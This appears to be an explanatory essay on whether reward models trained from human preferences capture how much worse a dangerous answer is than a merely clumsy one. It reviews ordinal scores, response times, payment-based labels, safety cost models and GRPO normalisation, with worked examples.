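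A reward model can also learn grades for single responses. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the language model reads a response and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s)\,P(s_B<s)$$

Training raises this probability for the response that the rater chose, and the final reward is the average score. The same predicted win rate can therefore go with different gaps in reward, which Bradley-Terry doesn't allow. If A always scores 9, its predicted win rate is 100% whether B always scores 8 or always scores 1.

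Choices alone don't determine which of these the model learns. Training on them tends to push chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, so an answer with an obvious spelling error and one that gives a dangerous dose could end up equally far below their rivals. The researchers add labels of "bad", "normal" or "good" for individual responses, tied to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. These labels can place the misspelled answer near the middle and the dangerous one at the bottom, but they can't separate a dangerous answer from a merely useless one, because both are "bad".

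Without quality labels, a 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, against 71.3% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same language model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Adding quality labels raised accuracy on a benchmark of checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers blame noise in the general labels, which an AI had assigned and people had only lightly corrected.

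A test on role-playing conversations used finer manual labels and included a Bradley-Terry model with a margin. The combined score measures how well a model chooses between two responses and finds the best and worst of several.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Scores from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
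| Scores with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Most of the new loss's benefit came from the margin, and quality labels added more. The labels also cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. This error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy when sorting responses into the three quality levels. It comes closer than a ranking score to testing whether the model can judge the size of quality differences, but it is still a coarse test.

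### Why a quick answer suggests a large gap

Raters have to judge how strong their preferences are to give graded labels, but their response times can be recorded without asking them anything extra. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person who has read both options accumulates evidence, which varies randomly but drifts towards the better option at an average rate $v$. The person decides when the evidence reaches $+a$ or $-a$, two barriers at equal distances from the start.

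A difference in quality shows up as drift. A cautious person has a high barrier, and so decides more slowly but more consistently. In units where the random fluctuation has variance 1 per second, the chance of choosing the better option is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a log-odds gap of $d=2av$. Now write $c=1$ for a choice of the better option and $c=-1$ for the worse one, and let $t$ be the decision time. The averages are

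$$\mathbb E[c]=\tanh(av),\qquad \mathbb E[t]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Dividing them cancels the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\frac{\mathbb E[c]}{\mathbb E[t]}=\frac{v}{a}=\frac{d}{2a^2}$$

As the gap grows, the average choice approaches 1, but the average time keeps falling roughly in proportion to $1/d$. Suppose a rater needs ten seconds on average to decide a tie, not counting reading time, so that $a^2=10$. Raising the gap from 6 to 9 increases the share choosing the correct answer from 99.75% to 99.99% and cuts the average decision time from 3.3 seconds to 2.2.

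Fisher information shows how much this helps. The likelihood of a choice and its time depends on the drift through the factor $e^{vac-v^2t/2}$. The slope of its logarithm is $ac-vt$, which changes at the rate $-t$ as $v$ increases, so the information about $v$ is the average decision time. Converted to the log-odds gap, it is

$$I(d)=\frac{\mathbb E[t]}{4a^2}=\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

At a tie this equals 0.25, the same as for the choice alone. For large gaps it falls like $1/(2d)$ instead of $e^{-d}$.

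| Gap | Average decision time | Labels for a standard error of 0.5, choices only | Labels, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 seconds | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 7.6 seconds | 38 | 21 |
| 4 | 4.8 seconds | 226 | 33 |
| 6 | 3.3 seconds | 1,622 | 48 |
| 9 | 2.2 seconds | about 32,400 | 72 |

Unanimous votes also stop being a problem. If 20 raters all choose the correct answer over the dangerous one and take 66 seconds in total, the estimated gap is $2\times10\times20/66$, or about 6, with a standard error of about 0.8.

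These figures assume that the developer knows the barrier. Dividing total choices by total time gives $v/a$ even if the barrier is unknown, and that is enough to rank options for one person. Calculating the log-odds gap also requires $a^2$. In one of the datasets Li and colleagues used, the fitted barriers ran from 0.715 to 2.467, so the same choices and times could imply gaps that differ by a factor of 12. A developer could estimate each rater's barrier from closer pairs, where the share of choices measures the gap well.

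### Tests on snacks and gambles

Li and colleagues first tested the method on artificial problems with ten options each. They varied the strength of preference by scaling the differences between options, and simulated 50 answers at a time. With choices alone, the chance of finding the best option rose as preferences grew stronger, then fell because nearly every answer had become predictable. Adding decision times improved the results, most of all for strong preferences. For weak preferences, the times helped little but did no harm.

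They then turned to three datasets of real choices and response times:

- 42 people chose between pairs of gambles, each offering an equal chance of two foods.
- 31 people compared 17 snacks with one fixed snack, ten times each.
- 39 people chose between pairs of snacks.

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model for each person and used it to simulate new answers. The learning method had a fixed number of seconds to find that person's favourite option, and the researchers repeated each simulation 300 times. On all three datasets, the method made fewer errors with choices and response times together than with choices alone.

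A design that favoured near-ties did worst of these approaches. It had helped at moderate preference strengths in the artificial problems, but there the researchers had supplied the true preferences and treated every question as taking the same time. With real time limits, the design had to estimate which pairs were close, and close pairs took longer to answer. The extra time is probably the weaker reason for the poor result. In the drift-diffusion model, a tie takes only 1.3 times as long to answer as a pair with a gap of 2, but gives 2.4 times as much information about its own gap. Bad early estimates of which pairs were close may explain much of the poor result.

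These tests were based on real people, but the methods learned from answers simulated with the same model that the method assumes. That model leaves out distraction, fatigue and any other influence on speed. People also took in the snack options quickly, in an average of 0.37 seconds in the dataset with the fixed snack and 0.75 seconds in the food gambles, so ignoring this delay made little difference.

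*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to reward models, where most pairs are labeled only once, so there are no repeated times to average. Its method first estimates how long each comparison should take, then uses a loss designed so that small errors in that estimate barely affect the reward. The error bounds are nearly as good as if the true average times were known. The method does not protect against raters whose speed depends on something other than preference.

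### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups comparisons for which speed should mean roughly the same thing, such as one rater's judgements of texts of similar length. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps, without converting seconds into a gap size.

If $s_1,\ldots,s_k$ are the predicted gaps in that order, each measured from the chosen response to the rejected one, the model gives the observed ranking the probability

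$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Including it penalises the model for predicting that the rejected response is better. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix timed and untimed labels.

The order of the response times shows which gap is larger but not by how much, and the loss still falls as the largest gap in a group grows. The method relies on many overlapping comparisons to determine the relative sizes of the gaps, but it doesn't require knowledge of each rater's barrier or the exact relationship between speed and preference.

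To check whether a model learns how much better one item is than another, the researchers correlated the true distance between two items' rewards with the predicted distance. A score of 1 means the distances match apart from their scale, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. They used artificial datasets of 50 comparisons, ran each one 100 times, and made some groups of raters much faster than others.

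| How the researchers generated choices and times | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with one big group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Bradley-Terry choices, separate noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The grouping was necessary because pooling all the raters gave worse results than ignoring the times. The gain was smallest in the most realistic of the three settings, where a drift-diffusion process produced the times.

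The method did less well on real language data. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, four raters judged each pair, and the dataset records how long each rater took and whether their preference was "slight" or "clear". Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one judgement per pair and tried several signals of preference strength. The scores below are from RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 runs.

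| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Rater's stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order. The researchers had grouped comparisons by rater and by eight ranges of text length, but the recorded time also covered grading the preference, marking categories and writing a justification. A rater with a strong opinion may well have written more about it. Stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance ($p=0.41$).

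Agreement among raters was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, the model reached Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so raters made far more judgements overall. Agreement also barely distinguishes one large gap from another, since four raters all choose the better response 82% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99% at a gap of 6.

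### What the times leave out

Reading time may be the biggest obstacle to using response times in language data. Suppose a developer subtracts an estimated reading time from each record, and the estimate is off by one second. For the correct and dangerous answers, the average decision time of 3.3 seconds becomes 4.3 or 2.3, and the estimated gap becomes 4.6 or 8.6, respectively, instead of 6. For the correct and clumsy answers, the same error only moves the estimated gap between 0.45 and 0.56. An error of one second is optimistic, because two long answers can take minutes to read.

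The effect of inattention depends on how long the inattentive answers take. If 10% of answers are random clicks after one second, the estimated gap for the dangerous pair is still 5.8, because those clicks lower the total time as well as the agreement. With choices alone, it would be 2.9. If the random answers come after a 30-second interruption, the estimate using times falls to 3.0. Li and colleagues name the varying focus of online workers as a limitation and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers, but this would be hard to arrange for a large workforce.

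A difference that no rater notices matters more than either kind of inattention. Hurried raters who overlook the deadly drug interaction split 65 to 35, and the drift-diffusion model predicts that they take almost as long as they would over a tie. Their response times, like their choices, therefore indicate a small gap.

### Obvious differences and important ones

A rater can reject a response with an obvious spelling error as quickly as one that recommends a dangerous dose, so a quick choice is no better evidence of high stakes than a unanimous one.

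High stakes can slow people down. Suppose a rater takes more care over medical questions and doubles the barrier, while the drift stays the same. The true gap rises from 6 to 12, because the rater gathers more evidence and so chooses more reliably. The average decision time doubles to 6.7 seconds. A developer who assumes the old barrier would estimate a gap of 3 from that time.

Grades could in principle capture importance better, since a developer can ask about it directly, but the answer depends on the wording. If "slightly better" is defined to mean that 75% of people would agree, a corrected spelling and a safe dose in place of a dangerous one both deserve the top grade, because almost everyone would prefer them. If the developer instead asks how much the difference matters, the same rater might call the corrected spelling "slightly better" and the safe dose "significantly better". Those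 grades contain information about stakes, but a loss that maps "slightly better" to 75% agreement would then predict that a quarter of raters prefer the misspelt version.

Raters also need to use the grades in the same way. One person's "significantly better" may be another's "better", and grouping by rater, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, helps only if each person is consistent over time. The weak result for stated strength on MultiPref doesn't settle this, because the dataset had only two grades and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade to rank against.

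Even a consistent rater can't show how large a gap is once it reaches the top grade. If "significantly better" is the top grade and starts at a gap of 3, the gaps of 4, 6 and 9 all get the same label. To tell them apart, a developer needs either more grades at the top of the scale or a question with no upper limit, such as how much the rater would pay to avoid the worse answer.

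## Whether preference data understates large safety gaps

In the example from Whitfill and Slocum, a spelling error and dangerous medical advice get the same log-odds gap because both lose nearly every comparison. Chains of intermediate answers, response times and better training losses could measure that gap more precisely, but no statistical method can show that one error is more serious if people make the same choices in both cases.

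### What a ranking leaves open

Whitfill and Slocum prove that "this one is better" labels cannot always identify the preferred policy, using only two policies and two prompts. Suppose policy A gives a safe painkiller dose but misspells a word in a cover letter, and policy B writes a flawless letter but gives a dangerous dose. One developer cares more about the dose and prefers A, while another cares more about the letter and prefers B. Both prefer the safe dose to the dangerous one and the flawless letter to the misspelt one, so they give identical labels however many comparisons they make. An algorithm given identical data must return the same policy to both, so one developer gets the wrong policy.

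The second developer is implausible. An algorithm that assumed medical errors matter more than spelling would work well for most real developers, but the theorem requires success for every consistent preference, including absurd ones. It also assumes that labels contain no noise, and under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise carries the information about the size of a gap. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if a person's choices followed the model, many noisy comparisons of each pair would recover how much that person values each response, up to a constant.

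Preference data can reflect the size of a safety gap only if raters make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In Whitfill and Slocum's made-up units, removing a critical medical error is worth 100 and a small improvement is worth 0.2. If 55% of raters prefer the small improvement, its log-odds gap is 0.2. Keeping the gaps in proportion to the stakes would then require a gap of 100 for the medical error, so raters would have to choose the dangerous advice less than once in $10^{43}$ comparisons, and nobody is that consistent. A reward model that matches real choice frequencies therefore cannot also keep such different stakes in proportion.

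The same problem arises within a single prompt, because a policy can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the reward model has learned every log-odds gap perfectly, and one policy always gives the clumsy painkiller answer. Another policy usually gives the correct answer, which scores 0.5 higher than the clumsy one, but sometimes gives the dangerous answer, which scores 5.5 lower than the clumsy one. The second policy has the higher average reward as long as it gives the dangerous answer less than one time in 12. If the developer thinks the harm from the dangerous answer is 1,000 times as important as the gain in clarity, the limit should be about one in 1,000.

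Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in a real training run, tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs while they trained a policy with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may reflect noise or overfitting, but where training did sacrifice one pair for another, the labels contained no information about which pair mattered more.

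### Asking what an improvement is worth

To collect that information, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming a price made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the rater valued a proper answer at 6.34. In another, a rater valued a more formal explanation of the nuclear family at 0.13.

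If $w$ is the stated payment for a pair, the new loss is

$$\left(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w\right)^2$$

Like IPO, this method uses a squared error, but its target is the payment rather than a value that is the same for every labelled pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough payments identify the best policy if the payments are accurate and each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater.

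The payments raters state are an imperfect measure of the gap between two responses. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are often similar. Raters agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. A rater who overlooks a deadly drug interaction will offer nothing to avoid it.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared the gaps implied by two trained policies with payments on held-out pairs. The policy trained on payments had a mean squared error 55.92% lower than the one trained with DPO on choices. This figure is hard to interpret because squared error depends on the units. If three payments are 1, 2 and 3, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 gets the proportions right but has the same squared error as one that predicts zero every time. For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the standard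 deviation of Bradley-Terry rewards. They don't say whether they put both sets of predictions on a common scale before computing the error, so part of the 56% reduction could come from different units.

They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. The shape of the payment distribution doesn't test the model, because the model's logistic curve describes how judgements of one pair vary, not how gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

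### Three experiments with payments

The first experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which policy they preferred overall. Each training method could choose any blend of the two, and it counted as correct if it gave more weight to the preferred policy. With one choice per prompt, DPO favours the policy that wins on at least two prompts, while the payment-based method favours the policy with the larger total value.

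Over 401 cases, payments selected the preferred policy 90.3% of the time and choices 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, payments were right 92% of the time and choices 33% (both could be right if the rater was indifferent). Counting wins failed in about one in six of all cases, which gives some idea of how often the theorem's problem arises in a small, realistic setting. The results may overstate the advantage of payments, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

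In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human raters. The payment-based method used the exact difference between two responses' scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a large set of these pairs, the payment-based method raised the average reward by about 50% more than DPO did. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences.

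That result shows how useful exact differences would be if raters could supply them. The same reward model provided the training labels and scored the results, which favours the method trained on its scores. DPO's labels also always preferred the higher-scoring response, so DPO could not learn the size of a gap from how often labels disagreed, as it might with human raters.

The third experiment repeated the training with the real payments. All figures in the table are percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

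| Measure | Choices (DPO) | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by rated importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Payments made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was barely better than guessing for both methods. They slightly improved accuracy on important and substantive differences and reduced it on stylistic ones, which was the intended trade-off. The Arena-Hard result rose by 55% in relative terms, but by only 2.1 percentage points. The paper gives no error margins for these figures.

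Results also varied widely with the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Accuracy was 50% for choices and 65% for payments with a weaker penalty, but 34% for both with a stronger one, which is below chance. Payments did better on the payment-weighted scores at all three settings, by 4 to 28 points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. None of the experiments measured safety separately.

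### Whether learned gaps follow severity

A direct test would need harmful answers of known severity and many raters for each pair. A researcher could then compare a standard reward model's score gaps with both the raters' log-odds and the severity of the harm. Each available study covers only part of this test.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief, and people recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and has lasting effects.

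Reward models seem to represent some information about how harmful an answer is. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representation to sort PKU-SafeRLHF answers into harmless, slightly harmful and more harmful. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time with the best 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 75.6% for a Llama 3.1 baseline of the same size. With one 13-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy was only 48.0%.

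These tests don't measure the reward itself. The score layer reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the result can be unaffected by a direction that distinguishes mild from serious harm. Huo and colleagues also merged moderate and severe harm into one class, so their results don't show whether a reward model can separate the two.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared reward model scores for three kinds of response to requests that a chatbot should refuse: ideal refusals, flawed refusals, such as judgmental ones, and answers with the disallowed content. Scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness did not separate the three groups. Its training data contained no unsafe requests, so this severe understatement of a safety gap came from missing comparisons rather than lopsided ones.

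*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) tests its model on pairs where raters chose one response as safer. The full model had an average gap of 1.71 and ranked 76.3% of these pairs correctly. A version trained without the paper's extra data had a larger average gap, 1.81, but ranked only 66.1% correctly, so the larger gap did not indicate better safety judgement. The descriptions of two other test sets in the paper mention "severity", but those sets keep the answer the same and vary only the strictness of the safety guideline.

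Studies of calibration give a little more evidence. *WildReward* (2026) reports that its model ranks responses more accurately when their scores differ more, so developers can use the difference as a sign of confidence. That model learned from ordered ratings rather than pairwise choices, and the researchers fitted a new scale before converting its scores to probabilities. *InfAlign* (2024) compares scores with ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same score gap could separate two fairly similar responses to one prompt but an average and an excellent response to another.

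There is therefore little direct evidence on whether reward gaps reflect the severity of errors. A developer could test this by taking a few hundred correct medical answers and making two copies of each, one with a spelling error added and one with the dose changed to a dangerous one. If the reward falls by about the same amount for both copies, it doesn't reflect severity. The test needs no new ratings, because the editor already knows which change could injure someone.

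### Separate models of harm

Many safety researchers train a second model, the cost model, to score how harmful a response is, rather than use one reward for everything. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also label each response safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss. If response 1 is the more harmful of a pair, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

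$$-\log\sigma(c_1-c_2)-\log\sigma(s_1c_1)-\log\sigma(s_2c_2)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with costs in place of rewards. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The zero point gives costs an absolute meaning that ordinary rewards lack, so a developer can compare the cost of a medical answer with the cost of an answer about explosives.

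It doesn't solve the problem of measuring how large a safety gap is. If every rater calls two answers unsafe, the last two terms keep pushing both costs up, whether the likely result is a rash or a death. A direct comparison shows which answer is worse, but raters would nearly all agree on that too, so it gives little information about how much worse. The loss doesn't use the severity grades.

Even so, the cost model that Ji and colleagues trained followed human severity judgements fairly well. When people graded the safety of answers, average cost rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of zero fell close to the boundary between unsafe and safe grades. This is the most encouraging measurement here, but it establishes only the order of the grades, not the distance between them, so an answer with twice the cost may not do twice the harm.

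Severity is hard to recognise even with explicit labels. Ji and colleagues also trained a classifier on the three severity levels. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy but identified only 64% of the answers at the highest level.

The size of the cost matters because Safe RLHF limits the policy's average cost. Suppose the limit is zero, harmless answers have a cost of −2 and a severely harmful answer has a cost of 6. A policy can then give the harmful answer a quarter of the time and still meet the limit. If the harmful answer's cost were 60, the policy could give it at most about 3% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the policy meets its constraint, but a guarantee expressed in learned costs does not protect against errors in those costs.

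Other methods use the safe and unsafe labels more directly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that comparisons force a cost model to rank one of two harmless answers as more harmful, and replaces them with a classifier. This helps with false alarms, but a classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful doesn't measure how harmful it is. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO reverses any preference for an unsafe response over a safe one and adds a fixed margin between them, which is the same for mild and severe harm.

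Mu and colleagues added a reward based on written rules to the helpfulness reward. A language model checks whether each response has simple features, such as an apology or judgmental language, and the rule-based reward is a weighted sum of the results. The researchers fitted the weights with a loss that falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1, a margin they chose rather than derived from a measurement of harm. The combined reward then ranked ideal refusals above flawed ones and flawed refusals above disallowed answers.

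In a human evaluation, another policy, trained with human safety comparisons, produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The policy with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content 2.7% of the time and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. If preference data always understated harm, we would expect the policy trained with human comparisons to be reckless, but it was overcautious. This result doesn't isolate the size of the learned gaps, but it is evidence against the simple view that preference data always gives safety too little weight.

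### When the size of a gap changes the policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. A gap of 0.1 between the scores of the correct and dangerous answers therefore works as well as a gap of 6.

Real scores contain errors, though, and a larger gap makes those errors less likely to reverse the ranking. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous answer then scores higher than the correct one about 1.7% of the time with a gap of 3, and about once in 90,000 tries with a gap of 6. Multiplying every score by the same factor wouldn't help, because the errors would grow too.

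The size of the gap has a more direct effect when the developer trains the policy with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives the solution in the form used earlier, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time and the correct answer the other 99%. The table shows how many dangerous answers remain per million after ideal training.

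| Price of leaving the reference model ($\tau$) | Learned gap of 3 | Learned gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,249 | 503 |
| 1 | 503 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.06 |

At $\tau=1$, the dangerous answer's share falls from 1% to 0.05% if the reward model has learned a gap of 3, and to 0.0025% if it has learned a gap of 6. For a service that answers a million such questions, the difference is 478 dangerous answers. In theory, a much smaller $\tau$ makes both shares practically zero, so the understatement stops mattering, but training on a finite number of samples never quite achieves this.

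The exact solution also handles every prompt separately, so writing a better cover letter never makes the answer to a patient worse. The conflict in Whitfill and Slocum's proof appears when the available policies are limited. They are limited in practice because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

### What GRPO does to the scale

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

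$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplying every reward in the group by the same positive number doesn't change them. Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are.

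Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of rewards but can still lose the size of the gap. Suppose seven of eight answers about a painkiller are correct and one is dangerous. The dangerous answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its gap is 3, 6 or 60. If the eighth answer is merely clumsy, with a gap of 0.5, its advantage is also −2.65. GRPO therefore penalizes the clumsy answer as strongly as the dangerous one, even if the reward model has measured both gaps perfectly.

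The learned gap has a less obvious effect when the group contains all three kinds of answer. The table uses four correct answers, three clumsy ones and one dangerous one.

| Answer | Advantage if the dangerous gap is 3 | Advantage if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Clumsy | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Dangerous | −2.57 | −2.63 |

Doubling the gap barely changes the push against the dangerous answer. It mainly makes the clumsy answers look better, because the dangerous one now accounts for most of the spread.

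Understating a large gap is therefore much less harmful under GRPO than under the ideal penalised objective. But the normalisation also removes any extra weight a developer wanted to give high-stakes prompts. A developer who had paid for Whitfill and Slocum's kind of labels would lose much of the benefit, because a prompt worth 100 and one worth 0.2 would get advantages of the same typical size. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the usual dependence on reward size.

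Scale matters again when developers add several rewards together before normalising. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses this in a medical system that combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores. It measures the typical size of each reward before training and converts them all to a common scale.

When helpfulness and safety rewards are added without suitable scaling, an understated safety gap can reverse the ranking. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 4 points higher for a harmful answer than for a refusal, because the answer does what the user asked, and the safety reward is 6 points higher for the refusal. The refusal's total is then 2 points higher. If the safety model has learned a gap of only 3, the harmful answer's total is 1 point higher. Best-of-N and GRPO would both favour the harmful answer, even though each reward model had ranked the two responses correctly by its own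 standard.

### Gap size and the speed of training

Small gaps can also slow training. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the rewards given to a policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two of those responses. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, the scores provide little indication of how to update the policy.

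"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that as reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Halving every gap between rewards divides the variance by four, which raises this lower bound by a factor of about 1.6. The paper also proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly, because it gives a very high score to one response that happens to be good.

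To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. One kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together, giving it an accuracy of 100% and a reward variance of 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than models with accuracies of around 60–66% on the policy's own responses and variances of up to 0.63. Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, and one of them was an artificial extreme.

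The researchers first put all the rewards on a common scale, so the experiment compared only their relative spacing. Shrinking all gaps equally would not hurt a reward model's result, but compressing only the largest gaps would, because they contribute most to the variance. Suppose the policy gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time. The variance between the correct and dangerous answers is 0.36 with a gap of 6, but 0.09 with a gap of 3. An even mix of correct and clumsy answers has a variance of 0.06, so with the compressed gap, the dangerous answer has little more influence than poor style.

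That influence also fades as training succeeds. Once the policy gives the dangerous answer only 0.05% of the time, the variance at a gap of 6 is 0.018. In GRPO with groups of eight, about 8% of groups contain a dangerous answer when the policy gives it 1% of the time, but only 0.4% do when the rate is 0.05%. The last dangerous answers are hard to remove partly because the policy rarely produces them in training.

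Fast learning isn't always good. Razin and colleagues found that with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued. More accurate reward models achieved the same true reward while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) follows up by scoring reward models by how much each ranking error would harm training, instead of counting all errors equally. These scores usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

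### Is the understatement systematic?

Labelling mistakes and brief training can make a reward model understate a large log-odds gap, while unanimous labels can make it greatly overstate one. A developer who assumed that every large gap was understated and increased them all would make the overstated ones less accurate.

The case that preference data understates safety gaps is stronger when it is about stakes, but it concerns only the relative sizes of the gaps. If a spelling error and a dangerous dose get the same gap, one could equally say that the data overstates the spelling error. Preference data is worst at capturing dangers that raters overlook, such as the hidden drug interaction.

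How much an understated gap harms users depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Best-of-N sampling with one accurate reward uses only the order of the rewards, and GRPO discards most of their scale. Errors in the size of the gap do the most harm when training strongly penalises moving away from the reference model, or when a safety reward has to outweigh a helpfulness reward that favours the harmful answer.
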